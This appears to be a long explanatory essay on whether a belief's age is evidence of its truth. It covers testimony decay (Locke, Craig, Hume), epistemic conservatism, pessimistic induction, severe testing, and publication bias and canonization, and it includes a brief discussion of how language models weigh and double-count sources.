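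Agreement between groups with different biases is better evidence than agreement within one group. Vermeule cites an example from the political scientist Krishna Ladha. Three experts are each right 80% of the time, and two poor guessers are right only 30% of the time. On average, three of the five are right (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3). If their mistakes offset one another so that exactly three are right every time, the majority is always right, whereas the experts voting alone would sometimes be wrong. By the same reasoning, if two societies that have never been in contact arrive at the same belief, that may be better evidence than forty generations of agreement within one of them.

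### Keeping one's own beliefs

A person's own settled beliefs raise a similar problem. *Epistemic conservatism* is the view that already holding a belief gives some reason to keep it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a version in *Change in View* (1986), largely because human memory is limited. People remember conclusions and forget the evidence for them, so anyone who dropped every belief whose grounds they had forgotten would have very few left. Harman therefore allowed people to keep a belief unless they have a special reason to drop it, such as learning that the original grounds were bad. If a student decides from a test result that she has a talent for music, and then learns that the result was someone else's, she should drop the conclusion, but Harman's rule lets her keep it if she has forgotten that it came from the test.

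Kevin McCain offered a more exact version in *The Virtues of Epistemic Conservatism* (2008). On his account, a coherent belief stays justified until the believer has better reasons to think it false than true. It also loses its justification if the reasons on each side are equally good and its denial fits at least as well with the person's other beliefs.

David Christensen's *Conservatism in Epistemology* (1994) and later work objected that conservatism is unfairly partial to one's own opinions. If two equally careful people disagree on the same evidence, neither can settle the matter by pointing out that one of the beliefs is their own. Conservatism also risks creating justification from nothing. Someone who believes on a whim that a hidden coin shows heads would gain a reason to believe it just by believing it. Hamid Vahid's *Varieties of Epistemic Conservatism* (2004) showed that the name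 covers several different claims. Holding that a belief keeps the justification it once had is different from holding that believing something creates justification for it. The coin example counts only against the second claim.

Bayes' rule can explain what is right in Harman's view without giving one's own beliefs any special status. If a careful person holds a belief but has forgotten the grounds for it, they probably once had evidence for it. The fact that they hold the belief is therefore some evidence that it is true, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often such a person ends up with true beliefs than with false ones. A belief held by an equally careful colleague would be equally strong evidence.

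Harman's rule and McCain's give a belief formed yesterday the same protection as one formed thirty years ago. The older belief deserves more trust only if the person has since had real chances to find out that it was wrong. Repeating it to oneself every day doesn't provide such a chance.

A language model usually cannot list the documents behind its stored knowledge, so it is roughly in the position of Harman's forgetful person. It can reasonably start from what it has stored, but its inability to list those sources gives it no reason to discount a trial report that a user has supplied in full.

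### Entrenchment does not mean age

In everyday speech, an entrenched belief is an old one that people won't give up. The word has a technical meaning in the theory of belief revision, which studies how to change a set of beliefs without contradiction. In 1988, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson introduced *epistemic entrenchment* as a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant a reasoner would be to give them up. When new information contradicts the reasoner's beliefs, the reasoner restores consistency by giving up the less entrenched ones.

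One rule for ranking beliefs by entrenchment is that if belief A implies belief B, then B is at least as entrenched as A. Anyone who gives up B has to give up A too, so B can't be easier to give up. For example, "beta-blockers help everyone who has had a heart attack" implies "beta-blockers help heart-attack patients whose ejection fraction is 40% or less". The REBOOT trial, which enrolled only patients above 40%, is evidence against the general claim but not the narrower one. A reasoner who follows the rule can drop the general claim and keep the narrower one. Although the general claim is decades old and the reasoner may have first put the narrower one into words this morning, the narrower one is still at least as entrenched.

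The philosopher Nelson Goodman used "entrenchment" in another sense in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), one that does depend on history. For him, a term such as "green" is entrenched if people have often used it in predictions, whether or not those predictions succeeded. He wanted to explain why people generalise with some terms and not others, so his idea concerns the words in a claim, not how long anyone has believed it.

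### Convention in conduct, freedom in inquiry

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a long document that describes the values and behaviour it wants them to have and that it uses in training. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, ranks safety above ethics when the two appear to conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models can behave harmfully because of mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited understanding of their situation.

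Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may reach new and controversial conclusions when it thinks about ethics or other subjects, but Anthropic wants it to keep a very strong default of acting conventionally and respecting basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder and lying and support for fairness and keeping commitments. If Claude's moral reasoning seriously conflicts with those norms, Anthropic wants Claude to treat the conflict as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems.

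The default about behaviour resembles Chesterton's rule, since the AI keeps following a norm while it examines the reasons for it. The advice about moral reasoning goes further, because under it, conflict with shared norms counts as evidence against an argument. In both cases Anthropic appeals to how many people accept a norm, not how long they have accepted it. Under the jury theorem, this appeal to numbers is sensible for norms that societies with very different histories and biases have each arrived at, but weaker for norms that spread by copying.

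Separating conduct from inquiry also eases the Burkean paradox. Someone who follows a convention but openly records their disagreement, as Roberts did, still adds an independent judgement for others to use. A language model that endorses the same norm in a million conversations adds only about one judgement, and even that one is not fully independent, because the model learned from the same text that carries the tradition.

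## The case against counting age

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that a report loses credit each time someone passes it on, whereas Burke and Taleb expect a belief to gain credit as it gets older. A trustworthy eyewitness gives good evidence, someone who heard the report from the eyewitness gives weaker evidence, and a third person gives weaker evidence still. English courts applied the same principle by accepting a certified copy of a record as proof but refusing a copy of the copy. Locke complained that some people instead "look on opinions to gain force by growing older", so that a claim nobody sensible would have believed from its first author passes for certain a thousand years later, only because many people have repeated it.

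Bayes' rule supports Locke's claim that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". Suppose a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that a battle took place, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 9. The report then passes down a line of people, each of whom has a 5% chance of reversing what they heard. After ten people the likelihood ratio has fallen to about 1.8, and after fifty it is 1.01, which makes the report almost worthless as evidence. The ratio can never rise above 9, however long the line is.

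Locke still valued history and wished that more ancient records had survived. His rule applies to a single chain of reports. If two witnesses saw the battle independently and each started a chain, the chains' likelihood ratios multiply, so an old event with many witnesses can have better support than a recent event with one.

### Craig's calculation and Hume's reply

John Craig, a mathematician and clergyman, tried to calculate how fast testimony decays. His Latin tract of 1699 has a modern French translation, *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne*. Craig took as his unit the probability that one first-hand witness conveys by word of mouth. He gave each of the four gospels 10 units because they were written down. He assumed that scribes made a new copy every 200 years, and that each copying after the first cost a hundredth of a unit. Doubt also grew with the square of the time,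 so after T years the gospels had

40 − (T/200 − 1)/100 − (T/50)²/100

units left. This reaches zero after about 3,150 years. By word of mouth alone, the story would have lost its force after 800. Craig inferred that Christ must return before the written evidence runs out.

Craig took the square from an analogy with mechanics. He treated the mind as a body that a constant force pushes towards doubt, and under a constant force distance grows with the square of the time. He chose the rates himself and merely thought them close to the truth. In his formula, copying removes about 0.15 of the 40 units over 3,150 years, and the passage of time removes nearly all the rest. But he gives no good reason why time should weaken a text that everyone has copied correctly.

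Dale (2004), in *Craig, John*, describes a more charitable reading by the statistician Stephen Stigler, who took Craig's "probability" to be the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Units from independent witnesses can then be added, because adding logarithms multiplies the ratios. A total of zero means the testimony no longer counts either way, not that the events never happened. Even on this reading, the formula fails for dates after the total reaches zero, because the total becomes negative and the gospels would count as evidence against the events they describe.

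The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), thought it absurd to suppose that people would ever doubt that Julius Caesar existed, so long as scholarship and printing continued as they were. The chain from Caesar to a modern book is long, but its links are nearly all alike, and they depend on the honesty of printers and copyists. Someone who trusts one link can therefore trust the rest, and the mind moves easily from one to the next.

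This explains why people still believe ancient history better than it shows that they should, because a small doubt repeated at every link becomes a large one. Hume admitted that if each link were merely probable, all history would lose its force in the end. His reply works only if the copying is very accurate. In the example of the battle, if each person reverses the report only once in 10,000 times, the likelihood ratio after fifty people is still 8.6. Modern copying is often more accurate than that. A web page can reproduce a sentence from 1980 without error, but the sentence is then only as well supported as it was in 1980.

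### Bentham on the wisdom of ancestors

Locke's argument concerns reports of events, but the philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham attacked deference to old opinions in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824). He thought the phrase "old times" misleads people. An old man has more experience than a young one, but an earlier generation has less than a later one, which can add its own experience to the records it inherits. Bentham therefore called the supposed wisdom of old times "the wisdom of the cradle".

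Bentham thought the past had a lot to teach, but he wanted people to learn from what had happened to their ancestors, especially their disasters, and to give little weight to what those ancestors had thought. He doubted whether every member of the House of Lords under Henry VIII could read. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice whom English lawyers revered, sent people to be hanged for witchcraft. Bentham also noticed that nobody consulted their ancestors about how to sail a ship, farm land or treat a disease. People deferred to them mainly in law and religion, and he thought this was because those in charge profited from old abuses. He didn't, however, want to rewrite every law each year.

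This answers Burke directly. If knowledge accumulates in a "general bank", the living have more of it than any earlier generation. But the argument works only against people who defer to an old judgment without re-examining it. If today's doctors have reviewed a treatment from 1950 using all the evidence since, their judgment draws on seventy more years of experience than the original one, and the date of the original no longer matters much.

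Taleb would answer that the ancients could observe human nature as well as we can. They had as many people to watch, but they rarely had a comparison group.

### How useless practices last

In *Use of traditional medicine for dental care by different ethnic groups*, a New Zealand study, most participants justified using traditional remedies by family tradition and a long history of popular use. Some thought the remedies were safe because people had used them for so long. As with the village's mushrooms, long use is a fair argument that a remedy doesn't cause sudden poisoning, but a remedy that does nothing can stay in use just as long as one that works.

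Henrich, whose account of manioc supports deference to tradition, has also studied how traditions preserve mistakes. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) describe divination among the Yi, a farming people in Sichuan, south-west China. When someone falls ill, a diviner may drop an egg yolk into water and read the bubbles to learn which animal to sacrifice. A doubtful client can go to a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the procedure until they are favourable, so the check always ends by approving some sacrifice. Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works. The average answer was 64%, and only 9% said never.

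People who consult diviners care about accuracy. They compare diviners' reputations and seek second opinions, but the evidence they hear is distorted. Suppose that seven in ten patients recover whatever anyone does, and that people keep quiet about 60% of the failures. For every 100 patients, a villager hears of 70 recoveries and 12 failures, so divination seems to work 85% of the time.

Hong and Henrich simulated such a community over many generations, with a practice that succeeds 10% of the time. The simulated people learned from their own experience, from other people's reports and from watching what others did. None of them asked whether the practice did better than chance. Their estimates of its success rate rose when failures went unreported, and could also rise because people misread one another's behaviour. If a cure is worth ten times what the diviner charges, it makes sense to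 pay for anything above a 10% chance of success, but onlookers may think that whoever pays is confident of a cure. This second effect was small, with the average estimate settling at 14.5% when the benefit was ten times the cost and at 9.2% when it was five times. Prior expectations mattered more, and the average reached 34% when each generation started out strongly expecting the practice to work.

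A remedy can even spread because it fails. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modelled how people pick up treatments from one another and found that useless and even harmful treatments can spread faster than effective ones, though only under certain conditions. A patient who takes an effective remedy soon recovers and stops taking it, while one who takes a useless remedy stays ill and keeps using it where others can see. For example, if a remedy gains one new user for every ten days of visible use, an effective one that cures people in four days gains 0.4 users per illness, while a useless one that people give up on after eight days gains 0.8. Where the model's conditions hold, survival may be evidence against a remedy.

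Inefficient practices can persist even when people get quick and accurate feedback. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, tested this with 480 people in chains of four generations. Each participant had six attempts at feeding nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients, saw a score after each attempt, and then wrote advice for the next generation. The best solution was to give every plant one dose of blue, the cheapest nutrient. When all the plants were grey, scores started at about 660 and rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to the colours, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. Scores in those chains rose by less than 3 points per generation, which could easily have been chance.

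Both groups were about equally likely to copy the highest scorer. They differed mainly in how much they explored. In the grey condition, 78% of the solutions people tried were unique, compared with 52% in the coloured condition. A mistaken idea that seems right can therefore last because it discourages people from trying alternatives. The experiment covered only four short generations, so it can't show how long such an idea would last.

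Accepting what one's elders believe can still be a sensible policy. *The Agential View of Misfortune*, a paper on why so many societies blame misfortune on sorcery, points out that most of what children learn from the previous generation is useful and true, and that scepticism takes effort. People therefore accept most common beliefs with little checking, and a false belief that has become the consensus gains credibility because the others are reliable.

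### Repetition and belief

Repetition also makes claims more believable, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements and later judge the truth of a second list that is half repeats and half new statements. They tend to rate the repeats as truer. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) cites studies that found the effect for both true and false statements, and after gaps of minutes to months.

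The size of the effect is uncertain. A 2010 analysis of 51 studies estimated that repeated statements score about half a standard deviation higher than new ones. But 23 of those studies did not report the standard deviations needed for the calculation, so the analysts estimated them from the other studies. Henderson and colleagues planned an updated analysis but abandoned it because too many papers left out the necessary figures. They also warn that psychology journals mostly publish positive results, which may have inflated the estimate.

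If repetition makes true and false claims more believable to the same degree, it helps both survive and moves the likelihood ratio of survival closer to 1. Repetition also encourages the mistake Locke described. Someone who hears a claim for the hundredth time may feel surer of it, even if all hundred speakers got it from the same source. Like Harman later, Locke allowed people to rely on a conclusion whose proofs they had forgotten, but he required that they had once examined it carefully. He thought that people who had examined their opinions least usually held them most stubbornly.

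### Successful theories that turned out false

Divination lasted without serious tests, but some theories that passed such tests have also been rejected. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now regard as fundamentally mistaken. Three of them show how different such theories can be.

- From Aristotle's time until the late sixteenth century, roughly 1,900 years, most astronomers in the Greek tradition and its successors held that solid spheres carry the planets round the Earth.
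- In the late eighteenth century, chemists thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. The French mathematician Laplace used this theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low.
- For most of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory implied that a small disc should have a bright spot in the centre of its shadow. Hardly anyone expected this, and an experiment confirmed it.

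Philosophers use the name *pessimistic induction* for the argument that many of today's successful theories are probably false, because many successful theories of the past turned out to be. Laudan used it against the inference from success to truth, but it also counts against trusting a theory because of its age. Astronomers accepted the celestial spheres for 1,900 years, and the spheres do not exist, so forty years of acceptance can hardly guarantee that a theory today is true.

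The list can't show how often such theories fail, because Laudan chose his cases to make a point, as Taleb chose his ancient sayings. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory that still looks right, one could find half a dozen that don't, but he did not count.

### Three replies

Ludwig Fahrbach replied in 2011, in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change*, that Laudan's examples come from a time when there was very little science. If the amount of research doubles every 20 years, the share of all research that dates from the last T years is

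1 − 2^(−T/20)

which is 87.5% for the last 60 years. Fahrbach's own, more cautious figure was that at least 80% of all scientific work had taken place since 1950. He argued that practically all of the most successful theories had been stable throughout that period, so the failures on Laudan's list are a poor guide to the present.

K. Brad Wray objected in 2013 that earlier scientists could have argued the same way. The formula contains no date, so it gives 87.5% in any year if the growth rate is the same. A physicist in 1890 could have said that most of science had taken place since 1830, and that the wave theory of light had been secure for nearly all of that time. Within a few decades, physicists had abandoned the ether. To answer Wray, Fahrbach has to show that today's best theories have passed many more and harder tests than the ether theory had. That is plausible for the theory that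 matter consists of atoms, but he has to show it for each theory, and a large number of recent papers isn't enough evidence.

The second reply is *selective realism*, the view that when a successful theory falls, the parts responsible for its success usually survive. John Worrall pointed out in 1989 that Fresnel's equations for how much light a glass surface reflects at each angle reappear unchanged in the later electromagnetic theory, which doesn't need an ether. Laplace's correction to the speed of sound also survived, because it depends on air warming when it is compressed quickly, which is true whatever heat is.

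It is hard to identify the lasting parts in advance. In 1878 James Clerk Maxwell, who had created the electromagnetic theory, wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that there could be no doubt that a material substance fills the space between the planets, which later proved wrong. Still, the cases suggest a rough rule, since the equations and measured regularities lasted while the accounts of what lay behind them did not. For example, ancient astronomers' records of eclipses are still useful, but their theory of celestial spheres is not. An old theory's long record of good predictions therefore supports the regularities it predicted more strongly than its explanation of them.

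In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers tries to identify the safe claims directly. He looks for claims that at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state as plain fact, in a large, international and diverse community. He argues that no claim that met this standard has been overturned. One of his examples is that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy. The ether is not a counterexample, because nineteenth-century physics was a small and mostly European profession.

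Age is not part of Vickers's standard. A new claim can meet it within a few years if the evidence is overwhelming, as the claim that a coronavirus causes COVID-19 presumably did, and a claim that has lasted for centuries can fail it. But few scientific communities were large and diverse before the late twentieth century, so the standard's perfect record is short, and Wray's objection applies to it too. Agreement among 95% of scientists is also much less impressive if most of them are copying a few colleagues, as in a cascade. Vickers's diversity requirement makes such copying less likely but does not rule it out.

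### Newer claims are not safer

These replies leave the pessimistic induction too weak to show that most of today's well-tested theories are false. But its examples still show that a claim can last for centuries, and even make successful predictions, without being true. Together with the evidence on divination, they show that judging a claim by its age also requires knowing whether people would have reported its failures.

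Laudan's list does not show that the newer of two claims is more likely to be true. Every theory on it was new once, and some replaced something better. Francis Bacon argued in 1620 that heat is a motion of the small parts of bodies. His version was crude, and Laudan's list includes a later vibratory theory of heat, but his idea was closer to the modern view than the caloric theory that displaced it in the eighteenth century. The list includes both the caloric theory and the theory of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release. When the chemist Antoine Lavoisier overthrew phlogiston, he put caloric on his own list of elements.

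A newer claim deserves more trust than an older one when it rests on better evidence, which is a reason to judge both by their evidence rather than their dates. The REBOOT trial counts against routine beta-blockers because it tested them in patients who were receiving modern care. An editorial from the same month that made the same claim without new data would add almost no evidence.

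## The view that tests count and years do not

A year in which people believe a claim without checking it adds no evidence for it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) argued that we should ask what tests a theory has withstood instead of how probable it is. He called a theory *corroborated* if it has stood up to severe tests so far. In his account, a judgment about how well a theory is corroborated carries a date only to show which tests it covers.

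Popper did not consider a theory corroborated just because nobody had refuted it yet, since anyone can invent any number of theories that fit the accepted observations. He didn't just count favourable cases either. Fortune-tellers' predictions often come true because they are too vague to be proved wrong. Popper thought Robert Millikan's figure for the charge of the electron was better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, though far fewer observations support it. A precise number is easy to contradict, so it can face harder tests.

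Popper also thought that a theory's first few successes count for much more than later ones, unless a later test is of a new kind. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) describes a claim that passed many kinds of test. In the early 2000s, biologists working with fruit flies proposed that an enzyme called Dicer starts gene silencing by cutting double-stranded RNA into short pieces. Other laboratories then tested parts of the claim in yeast, a gut parasite, a worm, a plant, mice and humans, and learned much more than they would have from a hundredth experiment on the same fly cells.

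The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned Popper's idea into a standard for statistics. In the minimal version, from *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019), a claim has not passed a severe test if "little or nothing has been done that would have refuted it". A later article with the same main title (Mayo, 2025) requires that the claim agree with the data and that it would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. If we treat forty years of acceptance as one long test, survival supports a claim only to the extent that the claim would probably have been rejected if it were false.

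### Why Popper and Mayo distrust probabilities

Popper and Mayo both distinguish how well tested a claim is from how probable it is. "This drug lowers the death rate by 10% to 15%" implies "this drug lowers the death rate", so the precise claim can't be more probable than the general one. But it is easier to refute, so it can be better corroborated. Popper is right that corroboration and probability are different measures, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know how likely it is to work. Bayes' rule can serve both purposes, since the starting odds reflect how much the claim asserts and the likelihood ratio measures how much a test result changes those odds.

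Mayo objects that a likelihood ratio can be huge even when the test was weak. One of her examples compares the claim that 90% of swans are white with the claim that all swans are black. One white swan rules out the second claim, so the ratio in favour of the first is infinite, but the bird does little to show that the figure is 90% and not 30%. Similarly, the early beta-blocker trials counted heavily against the idea that the drugs help nobody, but did much less to rule out the idea that they mainly help patients with a lot of dead heart muscle.

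Her other objection concerns researchers who choose what to report after seeing the data. Suppose they compare a useless drug with a placebo on twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Even if a working drug always produced a positive result, a report of an effect would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. If the researchers had named a single outcome in advance, and their test detected real effects 80% of the time, a positive result would have a ratio of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16.

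A careful user of Bayes' rule can accept both objections. The likelihood ratio has to compare a claim with all the ways it could be false, and the observation has to include how the researchers chose what to report.

### How survival turns into evidence

Suppose people in some field drop false claims at a rate f per year and true claims at a rate r. Divide t years into n short steps. In each step they drop a fraction ft/n of the remaining false claims, so the share left at the end is (1 − ft/n)^n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−ft). The share of true claims left is e^(−rt) by the same argument. The likelihood ratio of survival is the second share divided by the first:

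e^(−rt) / e^(−ft) = e^((f − r)t)

Surviving for t years therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by e^((f − r)t).

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and lasts forty years in a field where people drop true claims at 0.5% a year. In a strict field, where they drop false claims at 5% a year, the exponent is 0.045 × 40 = 1.8. The odds rise about sixfold, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to 86%. In a lax field, where they drop false claims at 0.6% a year, the exponent is only 0.04 and the probability rises to 51%. A claim in the lax field would have to last 1,800 years to gain as much support as a claim in the strict field gains in forty.

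These rates depend partly on testing and partly on things like fashion and loss of interest, which can remove true and false claims alike. Suppose that a claim faces k serious tests a year on average. Each test catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, and people also drop a fraction b of all claims each year for reasons unrelated to truth. Then

f = 0.8k + b and r = 0.05k + b, so f − r = 0.75k

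The effects of fashion cancel out, leaving only the effect of the tests. The strict field's rates correspond to one serious test about every 17 years, and the lax field's to one every 750 years.

If years matter only because of the work done in them, we could measure a theory's age in work. Fahrbach proposes this in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*. By the estimate he used against Laudan, a theory that has lasted since 1950 has survived at least 80% of all the science ever done. This is a better measure than years, but it still doesn't count tests of the particular claim. A busy field can publish thousands of papers without ever returning to one of its early findings. Biologists who study immunity in flies recently went back to test 45 such claims.

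### What one passed test is worth

With the same error rates, a true claim passes a test 95% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which raises a claim's probability from 50% to 83%. Three independent passes multiply the odds by 4.75³, or about 107, which raises the probability from 50% to 99%.

This works only if the tests are independent, meaning that each new test has an 80% chance of catching an error the earlier ones missed. If three trials all rely on the same faulty blood test, the second and third will probably repeat the first one's mistake, and together the three may provide little more evidence than one.

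The table shows how much survival adds in the strict field, depending on what a reader knows about past tests.

| What the reader knows | Odds multiplied by (claim 10 years old) | Odds multiplied by (claim 40 years old) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim's age | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Nobody has tested it | 1 | 1 |
| It passed one test | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| It passed two independent tests | 23 | 23 |
| It passed three independent tests | 107 | 107 |

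Age makes a difference only in the top row. The 6.0 in that row covers both claims that passed several tests and claims that nobody ever tested. Even in a strict field, if tests come at random times, about 62% of the false claims that people still accept after forty years have never been tested, compared with about 10% of the true ones.

### When failures go unpublished

All this assumes that people hear about failed tests. Suppose that researchers publish only one failure in ten, and that a reader knows a claim was tested but has seen no report that it failed. If the claim is true, the probability of seeing no such report is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, since the claim either passes or fails without the failure being published. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.92. The likelihood ratio is 0.995 / 0.92, or about 1.08, so it would take about twenty of these apparent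 passes to provide as much evidence as one real pass.

Publishing one in ten negative results as negative is realistic for at least one area of medicine. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 review of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, they published only 3 as negative and another 5 with their results recast as positive.

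Nissen and colleagues built a model of how a false claim can become an accepted fact. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly and publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule after each paper, without correcting for the missing results. Once belief rises above a high threshold, the community treats the claim as a fact and stops testing it. Nissen and colleagues call this step *canonization*. If belief falls below a low threshold, the community rejects the claim.

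In one of their examples, a false claim gets a positive result in 20% of tests, a true claim gets one in 60%, and researchers publish every positive result but only one negative result in ten. A hundred tests of a false claim then produce 20 published positives and 8 published negatives. A reader who thinks everything gets published will triple the odds that the claim is true after each positive paper (0.6 / 0.2) and halve them after each negative one (0.4 / 0.8). Seven papers in the same ratio, five positive and two negative, multiply the odds by 3⁵ × 0.5², or about 61. A reader who initially gave the false claim a 10% chance of being true would now give it 87%.

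The same seven papers should have made the reader more doubtful. If the claim were true, about 94% of the published papers would support it, compared with 71% if it were false. A reader who knew this would multiply the odds by 1.31 for each positive paper and by 0.22 for each negative one, and would end with a 2% probability that the claim is true. So an AI that counts published papers needs to estimate how many failures went unpublished, or it can confidently revise its belief in the wrong direction.

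Waiting for more papers doesn't always help. If the average paper raises belief in a false claim, more papers will tend to raise it further. Nissen and colleagues found that in some conditions stricter standards made a false claim more likely to be accepted as fact. With a 5% false-positive rate, a 40% false-negative rate and strict standards, the community usually accepted false claims unless negative results were at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. It nearly always accepted true claims too, so acceptance did little to distinguish true claims from false ones.

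Testing may also nearly stop once a claim reaches the textbooks, because journals seldom want a study that only confirms what everyone already accepts. In the survival formula, f then falls towards r, and further years add almost no support for the claim. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that a published error matters little if everyone ignores it, but does harm once it becomes part of what a field accepts. One of its examples is the belief that stress causes ulcers.

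Nissen and colleagues describe two things that make real science more reliable than it is in their basic model. First, a negative result becomes more surprising, and so easier to publish, as a claim becomes better established. This seems to have happened with the hypothesis that animals with more symmetrical bodies have more success in mating, since the first papers all supported it and later ones increasingly didn't. Second, false facts conflict with other facts, which eventually forces researchers to look again. The model also covers only small claims that a field settles after one or two dozen studies, not claims like the link between smoking and cancer, which has survived a vast amount of research and the efforts of rich opponents to discredit it.

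### When a test record makes age redundant

Someone indoors who knows only that it is July will expect the air outside to be warm. Once they have read a good thermometer outside the window, the month tells them nothing more about the temperature. Statisticians say that the thermometer reading *screens off* the month. In the same way, a full record of tests screens off a claim's age:

P(true | test record and age) = P(true | test record)

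An AI that can read the trials behind a medical claim should therefore judge the claim by those trials and give it no extra credit for its age. For beta-blockers, the evidence includes the early trials, REBOOT and the other recent trials. Doctors believed the early trials for decades, but that adds no further evidence.

An incomplete test record still has some value, and the more complete it is, the more an absence of reported failures is worth. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, illustrate this with a staff picnic. The organiser says that a colleague called Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This means nothing if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, our confidence that he is coming should rise with the share of people who have replied.

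For a single test of a claim, with the same error rates as before, the absence of a reported failure multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4.75 if researchers report every failure, by 1.6 if they report half of them, by 1.08 if they report a tenth and by 1 if they report none. Hahn and colleagues also asked 72 students to rate arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive and hospital notes. The students rated arguments from silence as weaker than arguments from an explicit statement, and the size of the difference depended on the record.

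An AI that has no record of a claim's tests can use the claim's age instead. A claim that has lasted forty years in a field that tests its claims has probably passed some tests, even if the AI can't find them. But the AI then has to estimate f and r for that field, because forty years can be worth a factor of 6 or a factor of 1.04, depending on their values. If it later finds the tests, it should remove the credit for age so that it doesn't count them twice.

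AI systems can also run new tests. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes a system called POPPER, in which one language-model agent identifies something measurable that should hold if a hypothesis is true and designs an experiment that could refute it. Another agent runs the experiment. The system converts each result into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect, and multiplies the e-values together as it goes. If each new e-value meets that condition regardless of earlier results, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when there is no real effect. Rerunning an old analysis on the same data would break the condition, because the result is already known. POPPER matched the performance of nine biostatisticians and computational biologists in about a tenth of the time.

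The system's method partly answers Mayo's complaint, since it limits how often a false hypothesis passes. But the guarantee covers only the statistics, so a hypothesis can still pass without a severe test if the agent picks an implication that would hold even if the hypothesis were false.

### Counting each source once

An AI that reads twenty web pages supporting an old claim may have found only one piece of evidence. Suppose each report is right 65% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. Five independent reports that agree raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 96%. If four of them copied the fifth, the probability rises only to 65%.

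One obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction on 2,976 simulated situations with reports of that reliability and four levels of dependence between them. They had set all the probabilities, so they could calculate the exact right answer each time. They found that a model could follow the rule without getting closer to the right answer, and could get closer without following the rule. How much the instruction helped depended on what the model did without it. A model that already discounts copies has little to gain, and one that discounts them too heavily could get worse.

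A model also has to work out which documents share a source. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) uses a test in which two records with separate origins support the true answer, while one record, repeated many times, supports a rival answer. The model should choose the true answer however often the rival's record appears. In one version the model sees only the records, and in another it also sees which ones share an origin. Web pages seldom come with such labels, so a model has to look for signs of copying, such as the same citation, wording or unusual mistake.

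The model's own stored knowledge can be one of the copies. If it learned an old claim from textbooks and then retrieves a web page whose author used the same textbooks, their agreement is weak confirmation. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt an outside source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible than when it is an equally frequent error of another kind. It also warns that three AI agents built on the same family of models, or searching the same documents, may provide much less than three agents' worth of independent information. Asking several such agents is therefore a poor way to check an old claim.

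### Tests that nobody writes down

A defender of age can reply that most tests are never recorded. People use beliefs every day, and a belief that gives wrong results may fall out of use without anyone publishing a paper about it. In that case, a belief's age adds evidence beyond even a complete collection of journal articles, because long use is evidence of tests that the articles omit.

This reply is right in some fields. Engineers use a published figure for the stiffness of steel to calculate how far a beam will bend. If the figure were 50% too high, beams would bend 50% more than predicted, and builders would soon notice and have good reason to complain. Hardly anyone writes an article because a beam bent as expected, so a search of the literature would miss nearly all of these tests. If each of 500 users independently has a 1% chance of exposing a false figure, the chance that it gets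 past all of them is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. Surviving that much use could therefore multiply the odds that the figure is right by about 150.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, discuss the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's conditions for inferring from a lack of reports that there is no problem. These conditions help to show when informal use counts as a test. There has to be a source that would reliably detect the problem, enough time for it to detect and report the problem, and a listener who would receive the report. Builders who measure beams meet these conditions, but doctors who prescribe beta-blockers don't, because they have no comparison group.

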